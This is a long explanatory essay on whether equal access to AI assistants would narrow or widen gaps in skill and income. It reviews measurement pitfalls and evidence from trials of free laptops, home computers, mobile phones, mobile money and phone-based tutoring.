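# Will Equal Access to Capable AI Assistants Equalize Outcomes or Widen Gaps?

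## The question and the five premises of the equalizing argument

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose AI system that people can ask in ordinary language for advice, text, code or other work. People differ a great deal in how well they write, calculate, run a business or diagnose a fault, and these differences partly explain why some earn more than others. If everyone could use the same capable assistant, would the gaps in performance and earnings shrink or grow?

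Some governments have begun working toward equal access to capable AI assistants. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced with the government of Malta that every Maltese citizen who completes a course on AI can have ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, free for a year.

One prediction is that the assistant acts as a cheap expert, and that people who lack expertise gain most from it. For example, a competent writer's help is worth a lot to someone who writes badly but little to someone who already writes well. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US central bank, described a future in which millions of people get the tutoring, coaching and programming help that once required wealth, an exceptional education or a mentor. Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, calls this the "great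 equalizer" narrative and doubts that it applies as widely as its supporters think.

The rival prediction is that able people get more from the same tool because they notice when an answer is wrong and know what to do with a right one. David Holtz of Columbia Business School says, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access." Barr also described this future, adding that people who use AI more or pay for better models might pull ahead, but declined to say which future was more likely.

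Economists call the two mechanisms substitution and complementarity. Under substitution, the tool supplies a skill the user lacks, so weaker users tend to gain more. Complementarity means that the tool is more useful to people who have a particular skill, such as judging which advice to follow. Both probably operate at once in most kinds of work, so answering the question requires measurement.

### What a trial measures

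Comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't is a poor way to measure its effect, because those who take up a new tool may already be keener or better educated. A randomized trial avoids this problem by using chance, such as a coin flip, a die roll or a lottery, to decide who gets the tool and who joins a comparison group. With enough people, the two groups resemble each other in everything except the tool, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the tool, allowing for some remaining chance variation. J-PAL, a network of researchers who have run more than 1,100 such trials in over 90 countries, describes the method in its *Introduction to randomized evaluations*.

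To study gaps, researchers also need a baseline, which is each person's result before getting the tool. J-PAL's *Why Randomize* places this measurement near the start of a trial and a follow-up of both groups near the end. Researchers can then use the baseline to split people into stronger and weaker halves and measure how much each half gained.

Sorting people by a baseline score can make a tool seem to equalize outcomes even when it has no effect, because the score is partly luck. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) explains that a student who did unusually well on one exam through good luck will, on average, land closer to their true level on the next. The reverse holds for unlucky students. So the "weak" half of a class tends to rise and the "strong" half to fall even without a tool, an effect called regression to the mean. Comparing weak people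 who got the tool with equally weak people who didn't solves this problem, since the effect is the same in both groups.

Tests also differ in length and difficulty, so researchers often convert a gain into standard deviations (SD), a unit for the spread of scores. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*. Children in a reading programme read 20 words a minute, children outside it read 15, and the standard deviation among those outside is 10. The effect is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5 SD. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's old rule of thumb was to call 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but he based it on experiments done more than fifty years ago, mostly on American students. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, points instead to Matthew Kraft's survey of education trials in rich countries. Kraft found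 a median effect of 0.10 SD and proposed calling anything above 0.20 large.

This unit can mislead, particularly about gaps. Suppose weak and strong pupils each learn to read five more words a minute, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 among the weak pupils and 10 among the strong. Dividing each group's gain by its own standard deviation gives 1.0 SD for the weak and 0.5 SD for the strong. The gap seems to be closing, though every child gained the same five words. Rossiter and colleagues found that one extra word a minute equaled between 0.03 and 0.55 SD, depending on the study, and they want researchers to report the raw gains as well.

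Finally, researchers can offer people a tool but cannot make them use it, so the effect of being offered a tool (the "intention-to-treat" effect) differs from the effect of using it. J-PAL's *Rural Sanitation in Indonesia*, a teaching case with partly hypothetical figures, shows how to calculate the second from the first. In villages assigned by lottery to a sanitation programme, 79% of households own a toilet, against 60% in the comparison villages, so the offer raised ownership by 19 percentage points. Only 66% of the assigned villages received the programme, and 13.8% of the comparison villages received it anyway, a difference of 52.2 points. Dividing 19 by 0.522 gives an effect of about 36 points in the villages that took part because of the lottery. A minister deciding whether to offer the programme needs the 19-point figure, while someone who wants to know whether it works for those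 it reaches needs the 36-point figure.

### Three different gaps

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while using the tool. Unassisted capability is what the person can do without it. Income is what the person receives from work and from anything they own. A tool can narrow the gap between people on one of these measures while leaving the gap on another unchanged or widening it. Much of the disagreement about AI and inequality comes from using evidence about one gap to answer a question about another.

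*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in its simplest model, where the quality of assisted work roughly equals the quality of the AI, whoever uses it. Everyone who delegates then produces equally good work, but their own skills remain as unequal as before. The model also assumes that skill erodes with reliance on the AI, so some people may end up less capable than they started.

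That may not matter much to someone who will always have the assistant, but it matters to a pupil sitting an exam without one and to anyone whose job includes catching the assistant's mistakes.

Income adds a further complication. Barr separates pay for work from earnings on capital, such as company shares. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the Australian economist Andrew Leigh (2026) argues that pay might become more equal among workers while total income becomes less equal, because when AI takes over a worker's task, part of the proceeds passes from labour to the owners of capital.

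### Points or percentages

People looking at the same results can disagree about whether a gap narrowed, because it can be measured in absolute or relative terms. If two people score 80 and 40 on a test, the absolute gap is the difference, 40 points, and the relative gap is the ratio, 2.0. The table shows how different gains change each measure.

| Case | Stronger | Weaker | Absolute gap | Ratio |
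|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 80 | 40 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Both gain 20 points | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.67 |
| Both gain 25% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Stronger gains 20 points, weaker 15 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 1.82 |
| Stronger gains 40 points, weaker 30, no maximum score | 120 | 70 | 50 | 1.71 |
| The same gains, maximum score of 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 1.43 |

If both gain 20 points, the absolute gap stays the same and the ratio falls. If both gain 25%, the ratio stays the same and the absolute gap grows to 50. In the fourth row, the absolute gap widens while the ratio falls. When the stronger person gains 20 points, any gain between 10 and 20 for the weaker person produces this result, so an optimist and a pessimist can both accurately cite it as support.

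Laurence Roope's *Critical percentiles for equalizing growth* (2015) distinguishes relative measures of inequality, which don't change when all incomes rise by the same percentage, from absolute measures, which don't change when everybody receives the same sum. Economists also have "centrist" measures, which rise in the first case and fall in the second.

The choice between relative and absolute measures can determine whether global inequality appears to have risen or fallen. The World Economic Forum's *Absolute versus relative inequality* (2016) gives the example of two people in Vietnam who lived on $1 and $10 a day in 1986. If their incomes had grown at the same rate as the country's, they would have had $8 and $80 a day thirty years later. The ratio would be the same, but the difference would have grown from $9 to $72. Worldwide, the Gini coefficient, the usual relative index of income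 inequality, fell from 0.739 in 1975 to 0.631 in 2010, while the absolute version rose steeply. Martin Ravallion's *Competing concepts of inequality in the globalization debate* attributes part of the dispute over globalization to the two sides caring about different gaps, which is a disagreement about values rather than facts.

Ratios are also less reliable for test scores than for dollars or customer calls resolved per hour, where zero means none. If two people score 80 and 40, adding forty easy questions that both answer correctly raises their scores to 120 and 80. The ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.5, though neither person has learned anything. The absolute gap stays at 40, so it is the safer measure for test scores. For pay, both measures are useful.

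The last two rows of the table show a ceiling effect. The stronger person really gained 40 points and the weaker person 30, so the gap widened from 40 to 50. But no one can score above 100, so 20 of the stronger person's points go unrecorded and the gap appears to narrow to 30. Capable assistants make this more likely because they push many users towards full marks. In one task of the experiment behind *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 68% of the scores were a perfect 20 out of 20, which left the researchers little variation to analyse. This was partly because an AI model did the marking, and its average mark was 17.3, against 11.8 from human raters. Tests that are too hard have the opposite problem, a floor effect: if the weakest people score zero both before and after, any progress they made goes unrecorded.

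### The five premises

The equalizing argument runs from access to income, and it needs five things to be true along the way.

1. Everyone can get the same assistant.
2. The people with the most to gain use it.
3. Weaker users gain at least as much from using it as stronger users do.
4. The gain lasts and builds.
5. The gain reaches income.

The claim that assistants even out the quality of work depends only on the first three premises. A claim about what people can do by themselves also depends on the fourth. A claim about living standards depends on the fifth, but not always on the fourth, because an employer may pay for assisted work as long as the assistant is available.

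Equal access in the first premise means the same quality, in the same amount, at a price everyone can afford. The premise is false if good models require a subscription that some people can't afford, if free users run out of messages, or if the assistant works worse in some languages than in others. It is false today. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes a ladder of free users, paid users, power users and a few insiders who try models the public can't use. The premise is still worth assuming because prices may fall, governments may do as Malta has done, and the interesting disagreement is about what would happen if access were equal.

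Even when everyone can have an assistant, the people it would help most may not use it. In Malta, only those who finish the course get the free subscription. Unequal use can cancel the effect of the third premise even where that premise is true. Suppose the assistant adds 30 points for weaker people who use it and 20 for stronger ones, but only 20% of the weaker people use it, against 80% of the stronger. If the groups start with averages of 40 and 80, the weaker group rises to 46 and the stronger to 96. The gap grows from 40 to 50 and the ratio from 2.0 to about 2.1, even though each weaker user gains more than each stronger one. There is reason to worry about this, as Arab News' *Will AI level up skills*, a commentary by researchers, notes that educated workers already use AI more and that the firms now making it compulsory are mostly in highly skilled sectors.

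The two rival predictions conflict on the third premise, that weaker users gain at least as much as stronger ones. The same commentary gives the case in favour, which is that AI makes tasks easier to carry out, and difficulty in carrying them out holds back people with less schooling more than others. The premise fails where users must supply something the assistant doesn't, above all the ability to tell when it is wrong. In the theoretical model of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), skilled people check the AI's output and less skilled people rely on it too much. The gains have to be measured in points, and equal gains leave the absolute gap unchanged, so narrowing it requires weaker users to gain more. The premise can also hold without anyone benefiting, if the tool leaves weaker users' performance unchanged and makes stronger users' performance worse.

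The fourth premise, that the gains last, would be false if people's own skills fell back once the assistant was gone, or declined from disuse. It would also be false if the gains were real but better-off people built on theirs faster over the years, so that an early advantage brought further advantage (a Matthew effect). *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* describes a version of that danger, in which a population's skills can settle into separate clusters instead of one if the AI is good enough and certain other conditions hold. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, raises a similar concern about whole countries. Where people are poorly prepared for AI, they may come to use it in place of their own judgment and get fewer chances to develop that judgment.

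The fifth premise fails if people do better work but aren't paid more for it. Lichtinger's main objection to this premise is that a trial gives everybody the same task, while in an economy juniors and seniors, or cooks and lawyers, do different tasks, and AI may help far more with some of these than with others. Trials also mostly measure augmentation, in which the tool helps a worker do the task. They can't show automation, in which the firm gives the task to the tool, perhaps to an AI agent (a system that carries out the many steps of a task by itself once given a goal), and never hires the junior. Xupeng Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, model an economy in which AI evens out skill within each task but also shifts value towards assets that few people own. Lichtinger also sees a way that AI could narrow the wage gap. If AI lowers the expertise that a well-paid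 occupation demands, more people can enter it, and the competition pulls down the pay of those already in it. The gap would then narrow partly because the people at the top earned less.

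## Owning a computer: free laptops and home computers

Governments and charities spent much of the 2000s trying to close the "digital divide" between children who had a computer and children who didn't. Their programmes are a useful test of equal access because they gave a general-purpose tool to people who lacked it, often with little else. The children's school results stayed about the same in Peru and California and got worse in Romania, which suggests that lacking a computer was not what had held poorer children back.

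### Lotteries in Peru and California

The best-known programme was One Laptop per Child, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced in 2005. The team designed a cheap, sturdy machine called the XO and promoted it as the "$100 laptop", though governments paid about $200. Peru handed out 902,000 of them, more than any other country. Each XO held about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, puzzles, music tools and sections of Wikipedia. The XO didn't run Windows, and hardly any of Peru's rural schools had internet access.

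*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports the early effects of laptops in 319 poor rural schools. A lottery chose 209 schools to receive laptops, and the other 110 were the comparison group. After about 15 months, the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the comparison schools. About 82% of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26%. Yet average maths and language scores differed by only 0.003 SD, and the researchers could rule out a gain above 0.11 SD. Pupils with laptops did slightly better on tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed (0.11 SD on average), but a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

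Fifteen months may be too short a trial. Teachers might need years to learn how to use the machines, and pupils might benefit only later, in secondary school. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, tested both possibilities over ten years in 531 other rural schools, 296 with laptops and 235 without. The laptops had no significant effect on test results, on completing primary or secondary school, or on entering university. They did improve computer skills, and according to the researchers' 2024 working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run*, pupils scored 0.40 SD higher on using the XO four years into the programme. The gain on ordinary PCs was less than half as large, and internet skills didn't improve. Scores on an index of cognitive skills didn't improve either, so the small early gain on cognitive tests is weak evidence of a real benefit.

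There were also some signs that pupils in the laptop schools progressed more slowly. The share who moved up a grade each year was 1.0 percentage point lower than in the other schools, where it was about 87%. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) reports that this difference is statistically significant by itself but barely so after a correction for testing several outcomes at once. Pupils in laptop schools were also about two percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

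The lottery's two groups of schools became more alike over time. From 2011 the government gave some laptops to comparison schools too, and these schools had about 0.4 per pupil by 2019. In the laptop schools, machines began to break or go missing in 2014. The smaller difference in laptops pushes any estimated effect, good or bad, towards zero. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), Cueto and colleagues respond that the findings also hold for older pupils and earlier years, when the difference was largest.

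A rough calculation suggests that a large gain didn't go undetected because of the spare laptops. The second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016 rule out gains above 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading. If the schools had differed by only half a laptop per pupil throughout, and effects are proportional to the number of laptops, the largest gains compatible with the data would double to 0.10 SD in maths and 0.06 SD in reading. Even the maths figure only equals the median effect Kraft found in education trials.

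Fairlie and Robinson (2013) tested the effect of owning a home computer more directly in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*. They surveyed 7,337 pupils in 15 California schools and found that 24% had no computer at home. Of these, 1,123 joined the trial, most of them in seventh or eighth grade. A lottery gave 559 of them a refurbished PC with Microsoft Office in the autumn. The rest got theirs at the end of the school year, after the researchers had measured the results. Neither group received training.

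The computers did not change grades, attendance, discipline or credits earned. On a scale where an A is 4 and a B is 3, the effect on grades in all subjects was between −0.10 and +0.06, compared with 0.33 for the step from a B to a B+. Scores on the state's standardized tests rule out gains above 0.05 SD in English and 0.04 SD in maths, but not losses of up to about 0.15 SD.

These figures measure the effect of being given a computer early. By the end of the year, 81% of the computer group and 26% of the comparison group had one, so the effect of owning a computer could be nearly twice as large. Fairlie and Robinson advise against scaling the figures up, because comparison families bought their computers at different times and some pupils who had one reported that they didn't. Even doubled, the largest possible gain would be about 0.1 SD. No pupil in the trial had a home computer at the start,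 so the result suggests that equal ownership would have left these pupils about as far behind their better-equipped classmates as before.

### Lower grades in Romania and North Carolina

Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*, studied a Romanian programme that offered low-income families a 200-euro voucher towards a computer. In 2008 the government ranked 52,212 applicants by income per family member and gave vouchers to the poorest 35,484, which put the cutoff at about $27 a month. Families just below and just above the cutoff had almost the same income, but only those below it got a voucher, so comparing the two groups is close to running a lottery. Families could hardly cheat their way below the cutoff, because nobody knew where it would fall until the applications were in. But this method measures the effect only for families near the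 cutoff.

The researchers interviewed 3,354 of the families a year later. Winning a voucher had raised computer ownership by more than 50 percentage points. Children who won vouchers got lower grades in maths, Romanian and English than similar children who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation. They scored higher on a test of computer skills by about the same amount. They also did better on abstract reasoning, though that gain shrank when the researchers looked only at families very close to the cutoff. Children in the programme were already about 0.3 standard deviations below the national average on the exam at the end of grade 8, so lower grades would widen the gap with better-off children unless those children lost ground too.

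Among families that did not get a voucher, by contrast, children with a computer had better grades than children without one, probably because the children whose families bought a computer were already doing well.

Vigdor and Ladd (2010), in *Scaling the Digital Divide*, found the same reversal in North Carolina, using more than half a million yearly records of pupils in grades 5 to 8. Pupils with a home computer scored about 0.02 SD higher than similar pupils without one. But when Vigdor and Ladd compared the same pupils before and after getting a computer, scores were 0.010 to 0.013 SD lower afterwards and stayed lower for the three years that the records cover.

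Comparing pupils with themselves removes the influence of anything constant, such as their parents' schooling, but not of things that change at the same time as the purchase. Scores had often been falling before the computer arrived, which suggests that some parents bought one because their child was struggling. An effect of a hundredth of a standard deviation is also negligible in practice, so these records are better evidence against a benefit than of harm.

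Results from other countries are mixed. Cristia and colleagues surveyed earlier research and found that public programmes which put more computers into schools typically had no effect on maths or language. In 26 schools in Nepal, One Laptop per Child had no significant effect on maths and a negative effect on language, but in 27 schools in Uruguay it had positive effects on both. Neither the Nepal nor the Uruguay study used a lottery.

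### What children and teachers did with the machines

A home computer makes homework easier, but it also makes it easier to play games and chat with friends, and Vigdor and Ladd argue that young adolescents give little weight to rewards that are years away. In California, the computer group spent about 2.5 more hours a week on a computer than the comparison group, including about 0.8 hours on schoolwork, 0.8 on games and 0.6 on social networks. Total homework time didn't change. Fairlie and Robinson suggest that the useful and distracting uses may have cancelled each other out.

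In Romania, children who won a voucher for a home computer were 14 percentage points more likely to play computer games every day, no more likely to use the computer for homework, and less likely to read for pleasure. The education ministry offered 530 free lessons that matched the national curriculum, but shops didn't preinstall them and few families installed them later. About 9% of the households surveyed had educational software, while 65% had games.

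Peru's laptops left less room for distraction because children couldn't easily install ordinary video games on them, which may be why they did less damage. But they didn't create much study time either. Basic programs such as word processing, browsing and calculating made up about 45% of recorded use, games 18% and music 14%. Homework and reading time stayed the same, even though only about a quarter of pupils in the comparison schools had more than five books at home. Pupils with laptops said they had read an average of three of the 200 e-books.

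Teachers made little use of the laptops. The programme included a 40-hour training course, and in the ten-year study the share of teachers who reported training was 35 percentage points higher in laptop schools than the 28% in comparison schools. But their digital skills didn't improve, and they used computers in class for just 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in comparison schools, who averaged 3.7 hours. Cristia and colleagues point out that the laptops had no software tied directly to maths and language lessons, and that nobody told teachers which activities fitted which part of the curriculum.

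In the early study, only about 40% of pupils had taken their laptop home in the week before the survey. Some head teachers kept the laptops at school to protect them, and some parents feared having to pay for damage. Both worries were exaggerated, since only 0.3% of the laptops were stolen.

### When the average hides the gap

The gap between stronger and weaker students can change even when the average effect is zero. If laptops raise the scores of the stronger half of a class by 0.10 SD and lower those of the weaker half by 0.10 SD, the average effect is zero but the gap grows by 0.20 SD.

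To look for such a split, Fairlie and Robinson sorted pupils into 20 groups by their grades before the computers arrived, and found a clear effect in almost none of them. Cristia and colleagues compared schools with high and low earlier results, and found that neither group gained in maths or language. The small gains in reasoning and mental speed were mostly in the stronger schools, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

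Comparisons between groups of pupils are much less precise than estimates of the average effect. In California, the margin of error for English was about 0.10 SD on either side of the average effect. The margin for the difference between two halves of the sample would be roughly twice as wide, because each half has fewer pupils and the difference combines the errors of both. A trial that measured the average quite well could therefore miss a change of nearly 0.2 SD in the gap.

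The ten-year data from Peru suggest that the poorest pupils may have fared worst. In the working paper, Cueto and colleagues report that delays in finishing primary school were larger among children whose caregivers had less education, and that the extra use of laptops for entertainment came mainly from poorer households. The evidence for the delays is statistically weak, so this pattern is only suggestive.

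Vigdor and Ladd went further and concluded that universal access to home computers and fast internet would widen achievement gaps. They based this mainly on the spread of broadband. They didn't know which families had it, so they counted the internet providers in the postal area of each pupil's school and looked at how scores changed as providers arrived. Once an area had at least four, maths scores fell by nearly 0.03 SD among pupils who received free or reduced-price school lunches, a sign of low family income, and didn't change among the others. Reading scores fell by 0.025 SD in the first group and 0.012 SD in the second. Black pupils also lost more than other pupils. They also cited a Texas programme in which laptops had no clear effect on average but helped pupils with high initial scores more than the rest.

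The evidence for their conclusion is thin, though the conclusion may be right. The number of providers in an area is a crude measure of what happens inside homes, and the estimated harm from broadband was larger among pupils who had no computer. Vigdor and Ladd explain this by arguing that broadband prompted many families to buy a computer, which left a more disadvantaged group without one. The Texas programme also supplied software and teacher training, so its results don't isolate the effect of the laptops. Vigdor and Ladd describe its evaluation as randomized, while Fairlie and Robinson call it a quasi-experiment. The estimated widening is also small. Pupils who never acquired a computer were already about 0.475 SD below the state average in fifth grade, roughly sixteen times the loss in maths among the poorer pupils. Home computers probably didn't narrow the gap, and if they widened it,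 the effect was small.

### Parental supervision

Vigdor and Ladd's explanation is that parents in better-off homes supervise children's computer use more closely or can help them use the computer well. They had no data on supervision, but Malamud and Pop-Eleches did, and found that rules about homework offset about half of the fall in grades without reducing the gain in computer skills. Rules that limited computer time reduced the gain in computer skills and did not improve grades.

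Families, not the voucher programme, chose these rules, and the researchers asked about them only after the computers had arrived. Parents who insist on homework may differ in many other ways from parents who don't. Fairlie and Robinson avoided the timing problem by asking about rules beforehand, and found that neither curfews nor limits on television changed the computers' effect on grades. But they didn't ask about homework rules, which were the ones that seemed to matter in Romania.

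Better evidence comes from a randomized trial in Chile, which Malamud (2019) describes in *The Effect of Home Computers and the Internet on Children's Human Capital*. The trial covered 7,700 families with a seventh or eighth grader who had a free computer and a year of free internet. For 14 weeks, some parents received weekly texts with the amount their child had downloaded and how it compared with a typical child's. Their children used the internet 6 to 10% less than children whose parents got only a general reminder, and their use stayed lower after the messages stopped. Offering parents help with parental control software had no effect.

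The trial measured internet use, not school results, so it can't show that supervision raises grades. It does show that parents can change what children do with a computer when they know how it is being used. Malamud adds that the messages worked together with parents' capacity to be involved in their children's lives. If children need supervision to benefit from a computer, those whose parents have the time and knowledge to provide it will tend to gain more.

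### Were the machines too weak?

One objection to all this evidence is that the computers had little software that could teach. *LLMersion* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for learning languages at home, argues that no software available for One Laptop per Child's machines at the time could hold a conversation, listen to a learner or correct a sentence. On this view, the program failed in Peru because of what the laptops could run, and better software would have produced a different result.

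Part of the answer is that children often didn't use the better material available to them, as with Romania's free lessons. Malamud also worked on a trial in Lima that directly addressed the XO's weakness. Researchers gave the laptop to 540 children chosen by lot, and later gave about 350 of them free high-speed internet. They also provided tutorials on using Khan Academy, Wikipedia and the education ministry's own sites. Five months later, the children with internet were better at using it, but their school results hadn't improved significantly. The trial ruled out gains above 0.08 SD in maths and 0.13 SD in reading. Computer records showed that the children mostly used the internet for entertainment.

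Five months is a short time, however, and some research that doesn't rely on lotteries is more encouraging. In the working paper on Peru, Cueto and colleagues cite a study of schools that gained internet access, where scores were 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five. *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students*, a study of free laptops for older secondary pupils in India, found basic maths scores 2.3% above the average. The gains appeared in 2012 and 2014 but were negligible in 2013, which makes them harder to attribute to the laptops. Programs that adapt exercises to each pupil have also raised scores in some trials, so the software matters too.

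The objection therefore has some merit for AI assistants, which can explain a problem and respond to a pupil's mistakes, as nothing on the XO could. But the children in Romania and Lima had useful material available and mostly chose something else. An AI assistant gives pupils a similar choice, since it can entertain them or write their homework as readily as it can teach them.

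## Mobile phones: ownership, information, payments and teaching by phone

Lacking a computer turned out not to be what held back children in Peru or California. Mobile phones are a better test of what happens when a tool does remove an obstacle. They have reached almost everyone, and researchers have separately studied owning a handset, getting information, sending money and being taught by phone.

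Economists call whatever currently limits a person's results the binding constraint. A tool that removes it helps only until the next constraint binds. Suppose a farmer's harvest depends on whichever is scarcer, know-how or money for seed. One farmer knows enough to grow 2 tonnes and another enough to grow 6, and both can afford seed for 8. Free expert advice raises both harvests to 8 tonnes and closes the gap. If the weaker farmer can afford seed for only 3 tonnes, the same advice raises that farmer's harvest from 2 tonnes to 3 and the stronger farmer's from 6 to 8, so the gap grows from 4 tonnes to 5. In this example, whether equal advice narrows or widens the gap depends on how much seed the weaker farmer can afford.

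### Owning a phone

In *The economic impact of mobile phone ownership*, Roessler, Carroll and colleagues used a lottery to give phones to low-income women in Tanzania who didn't have one. M'Bale and Wright (2022), in *Can Access to Smartphones Bridge the Digital Divide in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, report that the trial had 1,352 women in four groups, though a seminar notice on Oxford Talks gives 2,000. One group received a smartphone, another a basic phone, and a third $18 in cash, enough to buy a basic phone. The fourth was the comparison group.

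Over thirteen months, the smartphones raised households' annual consumption per person by 20%. Consumption is the usual measure of living standards where few people have a regular wage. The increase is very large for one device, especially since only 34% of the women in the smartphone group still had the handset at the end. Dividing 20% by 0.34 would not give the effect of keeping the phone, because women who no longer had theirs may have benefited while they did, or from selling it.

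Phone sales also raise the possibility that the gain might simply be the value of the handset. The $18 group helps to answer this for the basic phone, but a smartphone presumably cost more than $18. The AEA RCT Registry's *An Experimental Analysis of the Economic Impact of Women's Smartphone Ownership*, the plan for a later trial by members of the same team, puts the ratio of benefits to costs in Tanzania above 2 to 1. A woman who sold her phone for its full price would have recovered only its cost, so sales can't explain the whole gain.

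The gains were largest in households where the woman kept control of the phone and the rest of the family used it too. But the lottery didn't determine who kept control, and the women who did may already have had more say at home.

### Farm advice and fish prices

Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach report in *Realizing the potential of digital development* that about two billion people live in smallholder farming households, and that most smallholder farmers have no access to science-based advice. Sending advisers to farms is expensive, and checking their work is hard. Phones can deliver the same advice at much lower cost.

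*'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice Technology Adoption Diffusion and Sustainability* (Cole and Fernando, 2021) evaluated a service that gave cotton farmers in India spoken advice by phone. The trial ran for two years and, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*, covered 1,200 farmers in 40 villages. Farmers trusted the service, relied less on their old sources of information and adopted the inputs it recommended for cotton.

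An earlier draft, Cole and Fernando's *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice* (2016), reported that yields rose by 28% for cumin, and by 8.6% for cotton among farmers who also received reminders. The change in farming practices is the more reliable result, because these are draft figures and the cotton figure covers only a subgroup. The draft also reported that the advice spread to farmers outside the service, who changed their practices and lost less to pests when more of their peers were in it.

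Other trials of farm advice by phone have had less success. AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* (2024) reports that some studies found farmers changed what they did, while others found no significant effect. It also points to limits of the format, such as short messages and one-way communication from expert to farmer. Advice to buy an input is also of little use to a farmer who can't afford it.

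Mobile service arrived in Kerala, in southern India, between 1997 and 2001. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007) found that as fishermen and wholesalers adopted phones, price differences between fish markets shrank dramatically. Crews could call ahead and land their catch where the price was higher, which pulled prices together. They already had boats and fish, so price information was all they needed to do this.

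However, Jensen's study is much weaker evidence than a lottery, because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. Critics have disputed both his method and his conclusion. The gap that narrowed was also between markets, which isn't the same as a gap between richer and poorer fishermen.

Phones can also favour people who are already well connected. Dillon, Aker and Blumenstock, in *How Important Is the Yellow Pages?*, produced a phone directory of local businesses in central Tanzania and chose by lottery which ones to list. The listed businesses received more business calls. Phones make it easier to talk to people one already knows, but finding new contacts is still difficult. A trader with many contacts therefore probably benefits more from a phone than a trader with few, unless someone also supplies a directory.

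### Sending money

M-Pesa, which started in Kenya in 2007, lets people store money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. Recipients can exchange it for cash at a local agent. ITIF's *The adoption of mobile money in Kenya lifted 194,000 households* (2018) reports that Kenya had 110,000 agents and that 96% of its households used mobile money.

Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimate that M-Pesa raised consumption per person and lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. The effects were larger for households headed by women. Suri and Jack link these effects to better saving, greater resilience to financial shocks and women moving from farming into business.

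Suri and Jack compared households by how many M-Pesa agents opened near them between 2008 and 2010, and found that consumption grew more in the following years where access had improved more. But agents weren't placed at random and may have opened where business was about to pick up anyway, in which case the estimates would include growth that M-Pesa didn't cause.

MIT News describes the national figures, the 194,000 households and the estimated 185,000 women who moved into business or retail, as extrapolations from the researchers' data. In *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, the blogger pgubb calls the work strong and careful but warns against basing large claims on a single study in one country.

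Still, M-Pesa could plausibly help poorer people more. CGAP's *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* attributes its success to the ease of sending and receiving money and to the dense network of agents, not to loans or insurance. People with bank accounts already had other ways to move money, so the service provided something that mainly poorer people lacked. It also required little skill. Users needed a phone, a nearby agent and someone to exchange money with.

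### A teacher on the phone

*School's Out* (Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng, 2020) reports a trial in Botswana with 4,550 families of primary school children, run when schools closed in 2020. A lottery split the families into three equal groups. One group received nothing, and another received a few maths problems by text message every week. The third received the same texts and a weekly call of 5 to 20 minutes, in which an instructor worked through the problems with the parent and child on speakerphone.

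After four months, the children who got texts and calls scored 0.12 SD higher in maths than the comparison group, while texts alone had no significant effect. The programme cost $19 per child with calls and $5 without. The researchers could test only about 65% of the children at the end, but the share was similar in all three groups, so dropout probably doesn't explain the gain.

*Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with almost 17,000 households in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Most children in the call group got one 20-minute call a week for eight weeks. Calls with texts raised maths scores by 0.32 SD on average, about three times the median effect of an education programme, and cost about $11 per child. Texts alone raised scores by 0.08 SD, with a clear effect only in Uganda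 and the Philippines.

The gains were largest in those same two countries, where schools had been closed for up to two years. In Uganda, 48% of fourth-graders who received calls could divide a few months after the programme ended, compared with 10% in the comparison group. The comparison group's figure had been 17% before the trial, so children had lost skills because of the closures, and the calls more than made up for that loss. However, Uganda's trial was also the last, and the team had become better at running the programme by then.

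Within the countries, children gained about the same amount from the calls whatever their starting level. Each additional operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) that a child could do at the start changed the gain by less than 0.01 operations. So the calls left the absolute gap between weaker and stronger pupils about the same.

The measurement is rough, though. The researchers took pupils' starting levels from school exam records in Kenya and from parents' beliefs about their children's level in Nepal, and filled in missing values with averages. Errors like these tend to hide differences between groups. The main scale also stopped at division, which limited the gains the strongest pupils could show.

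The results by caregivers' schooling are harder to interpret. Children gained about 0.56 operations when the caregiver had primary schooling, 0.40 when the caregiver had secondary schooling or more, and 0.29 in the remaining group, whose caregivers presumably had less than primary schooling. Angrist and colleagues conclude that the programme worked particularly well for children whose caregivers had primary education or less, which suggests that the calls replaced help that these homes couldn't provide. But the differences between the groups are statistically weak, and if they are real, the calls helped most in homes where the caregiver had some schooling.

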